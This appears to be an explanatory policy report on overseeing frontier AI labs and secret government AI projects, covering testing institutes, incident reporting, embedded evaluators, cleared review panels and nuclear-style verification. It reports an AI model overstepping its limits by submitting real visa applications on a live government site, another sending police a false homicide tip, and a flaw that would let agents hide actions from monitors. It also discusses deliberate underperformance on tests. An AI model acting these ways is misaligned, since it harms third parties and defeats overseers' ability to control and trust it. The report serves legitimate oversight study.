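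The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions, and its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to end its contractor support. The office concentrates on major weapons programs, and a $200 million prototype contract is normally too small to qualify. The director can choose to oversee smaller programs, but has fewer people to test them.

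### Early access to models

The government also tests models before their release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. That November the institute and its British counterpart made their first joint results public. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 36 percent of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks and gave some answers that its safeguards should have blocked, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

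The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and recently changed its name again to include "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, and cites two anonymous former officials who say it was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think working closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

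The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's equivalent receives. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing, so it spends as much as the center's annual budget within hours:

$10 million ÷ $49 million per day ≈ 0.2 days, or about 5 hours

The rules for early testing are now partly secret too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading companies in August 2026 to discuss its unpublished framework for frontier models. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post and so only weak evidence, describes a testing window of up to 30 days before release and a classified threshold. If the threshold determines which models the government tests, outsiders can't tell whether a company has skipped a test it had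 agreed to.

Government testers could work at a classified site more easily than almost anyone else, because an agency can give its own staff security clearances. But the Commerce Department can't order the Pentagon to let Commerce testers into a secret project. The center has also stopped publishing even its tests of commercial models, so the public would probably learn nothing from a visit.

### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

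On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period. That period ends on February 12, 2027, but the White House could extend the Force's work or hand it to an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

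The Force's first case involved Anthropic. A model was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The Force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", among other failures.

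At the October 15 meeting the Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a system through which labs would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains their two main definitions:

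- A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if no outsider is affected.
- A control near-miss falls short of that but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

The agencies also want companies to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, to reconstruct what the agents did, and to strengthen controls before restarting a system.

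These definitions cover cases where an agent escapes its test but stays on a sealed network, which would otherwise be the hardest accidents to learn about. The National Security Agency could receive a classified report of such an escape, but the practices are voluntary and don't make the reports public.

The Force might make reporting mandatory, and Clayton used the visa case to explain why, according to MeriTalk (2026). The charter reportedly proposes studying whether labs should have a legal duty to report, according to Hindustan Times. But Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Force does not appear to have issued a reporting rule by early December 2026.

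Michael is an awkward choice to receive candid reports, since he had held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had asked about a military operation. A lab might hesitate to tell him that its model had misbehaved on a Pentagon network. Hoefer points to a more general problem, that a frank report gives plaintiffs and prosecutors a record of what the company knew and when. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to write less down. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

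A reporting duty also works only if someone notices the incident. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and the company did not detect it until late September. Anthropic had access to its own logs in that case, but it has no access to the military's use of Claude Gov, so any report would have to come from the military.

### Evaluators inside the labs

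On September 12, 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The two companies have since interpreted the idea very differently.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems comparable to what its own risk teams have. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less independence. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs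 approval before it publishes.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models secretly work against their developers. Apollo can publish two reports, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce, another of the four, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and nobody is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

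Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected that these terms would make it easy to hide things. They may resent the company, but they had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and knew what outsiders had been able to see. OpenAI said it fired them over improper information sharing in an outside safety collaboration, which could make their former colleagues more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

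Even so, such visits can reveal problems that no outside test would. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact without the evaluators disclosing the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

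AI executives also promised outside audits in the voluntary White House accord they signed with Trump on September 29. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitment in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. The administration has not explained how it will check whether companies keep their promises, and the Associated Press notes that companies can dismiss evaluators they choose themselves or limit their access.

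An evaluation's quality depends on access even where nothing is classified. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. A classified site would probably make all three problems worse.

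### Clearances and what a cleared evaluator could publish

An evaluator who studies a commercial model on federal land might need a badge and an escort, but not a clearance. The evaluator would need a clearance and a need-to-know to examine a variant on a classified network or research done inside a SCIF. An organization such as METR would usually need a facility clearance too, and the obvious sponsor would be the agency whose project it wanted to check. Foreign citizens generally could not do this work. The agency could also withdraw access, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have mostly refused to review the merits of such decisions. State audit laws such as the one in Illinois cannot override these rules. OpenAI's classified contract might already allow independent checks, but the government blacked out the contract's oversight section.

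Publication would change even more than access. At Anthropic, METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction. A cleared evaluator's report would have to pass prepublication review, and if the program's existence were secret, the evaluator could not even mention the evaluation.

METR already does something similar on a small scale. It read the unredacted version of a 2025 risk report by Anthropic and concluded in its public review that the redactions were justified on balance. Readers who trusted METR learned that nothing important to the argument was missing. But when METR reviewed a later report, it found that Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out.

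JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, has long reviewed classified military work. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium cores of American warheads would last. It concluded in a public summary that most types would last at least a century. The full report stayed classified, but the summary gave Congress and the public a technical conclusion from people who did not work for the laboratories, and critics of a plan to build a new core factory could cite it.

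A cleared AI panel could publish conclusions of that kind, such as whether a lab follows its own safety rules or whether its secret models are much more capable than its public ones. But JASON normally studies what an agency asks it to, and it depends on government contracts. The Pentagon ended its contract with the group in 2019, and JASON survived because the National Nuclear Security Administration took over as sponsor.

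### Seven safety features for a state project

If the government ran the research itself, oversight would have to come from the project's design. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven features for such a project, drawing on interviews with AI safety and governance experts. She takes no position on whether the government should start one. The last column here is based on her proposals.

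| Feature | How it would work | Who would learn something |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report dangerous abilities, and staff get a protected way to dissent | The board, chosen executive officials, internal auditors and risk monitors |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can halt training briefly; longer pauses need senior approval | Project leaders and the president |
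| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts approve or reject major steps, with legal authority from Congress | The board, and Congress if it requires reports |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams check risk management and estimate the chance of catastrophe | Project leaders |
| Geopolitics division | Staff track rivals' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights | American officials |
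| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with international limits on AI | Rival governments, if they reach an agreement |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do in AI research | The board |

Most of these features move information upward inside the project. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to under an hour. The project could use a similar system to warn the president quickly about a dangerous model without telling outsiders.

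Only the verification project is meant for outsiders, specifically other states. Congress could also make the board somewhat visible, for instance by holding public confirmation hearings for its members or requiring an unclassified annual report, but the proposal doesn't include these measures.

One of the reporting rules could tell the public a good deal if the project published nothing but dates. Hastings-Woodhouse wants teams to report whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, rises by a set factor. She notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had used factors of two, four and six for their own evaluations. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year. The time between reports would be:

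12 months × log₁₀(2) ≈ 3.6 months

12 months × log₁₀(4) ≈ 7.2 months

12 months × log₁₀(6) ≈ 9.3 months

If reports triggered by a doubling began to arrive every two months, outsiders would know that progress had sped up but would not learn any method worth stealing. A rival state would also know, so officials might still refuse to publish the dates.

### Inspections that answer yes or no

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on how to check a secret object without learning its secrets. Suppose one country wants to confirm that the warheads another is dismantling are real. Radiation detectors could confirm it, but the readings would also reveal the design. An information barrier solves this by putting a computer between the detectors and the inspector. The computer compares the readings with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows the inspector only a green or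 red light. American scientists demonstrated such a device to Russian colleagues at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real weapon component.

Both sides have to trust the measuring box. The host worries that it secretly records the readings, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a pass. One remedy is for the two countries to design the box together and build several copies. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and takes another apart to check for tampering.

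A later method avoids measuring the secret at all. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed sending neutrons through a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and through the one under inspection. Say that nᵢ neutrons pass through the genuine warhead to detector i. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads that detector with N − nᵢ counts, where N is a number both sides know. If the second warhead is identical, each detector ends up at:

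(N − nᵢ) + nᵢ = N

If the warhead is real, the inspector sees the same number at every detector, apart from random noise, and learns nothing about the design. A fake gives uneven numbers. To stop the host from loading detectors to suit a fake, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead. A cheating host has at most a 1 in 2 chance of escaping each round, and at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping ten rounds. A Princeton team later demonstrated the idea with small metal cubes instead of warheads.

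Rivals could use a similar barrier for AI. Inspectors might bring a sealed set of tests to a secure site, where a computer that both sides had examined would run them on the lab's model and report only whether it exceeded an agreed danger threshold. The weights would never leave the building. The inspectors would still need a way to tell whether the lab had presented its best model and whether the model was deliberately underperforming. Nuclear inspectors have no ready method for detecting deliberate underperformance, because warheads aren't capable of it.

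Inspectors could also use repeated yes-or-no questions to work out a figure that one answer would not reveal. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, but if an inspector could ask about a different compute threshold each time, 20 answers would be enough to distinguish about a million possible values (2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000). The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

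### Chips that keep a record

Because satellites can't show what a site's chips are doing, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that the chips store evidence of it. During training, a chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model weights it held. The developer would keep a detailed record of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and check them against the developer's record, partly by repeating small pieces of the training. A large undeclared run would leave fingerprints with no matching record.

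Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. If 1 percent of a site's chips hold evidence of a secret run, the chance that a random sample of 300 misses all of them is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A sample of 300 would therefore catch the run about 95 percent of the time, even at a site with a million chips. This assumes that the inspectors know about all the chips and that nobody has tampered with the ones they pick.

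Because inspectors could read the chips in person, the method would work on an air-gapped network. They could protect the weights by doing the checking on a computer that never leaves the site. They would learn how much training the lab had done, a figure that frontier companies now keep from the public, but much less about how good the resulting model was. No chip on sale appears to offer this function yet, and Shavit's scheme would require chip makers to build it in or add it through secure software.

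### Would a military accept this?

Military commanders have sound reasons to refuse both methods. Any device from a rival might leak information, and a chip that records its own use could help an enemy work out when they are planning an operation. Governments already worry about leaks from ordinary chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Skeptics can also point out that no treaty has ever used an information barrier to verify the dismantling of warheads.

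But militaries have accepted intrusive inspections when they got the same rights in return. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors spent years watching the gates of a Utah missile plant owned by a private contractor, Hercules, while Americans did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on deployed missiles, and the host could protect the warheads' design by covering them to hide their shape.

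An agreement on AI could also leave operational military computers alone, as long as they were too small for frontier training. On the assumptions used earlier for newer chips, a 1-gigawatt site could perform between 3.3 and 6.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, so a 10-megawatt site could perform a hundredth of that:

3.3 to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is below the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law starts to apply, and a military could run existing models on such a site without admitting inspectors. The exemption would need to limit each country's total exempt computing capacity, since a hundred of these sites would add up to a gigawatt that nobody had checked.
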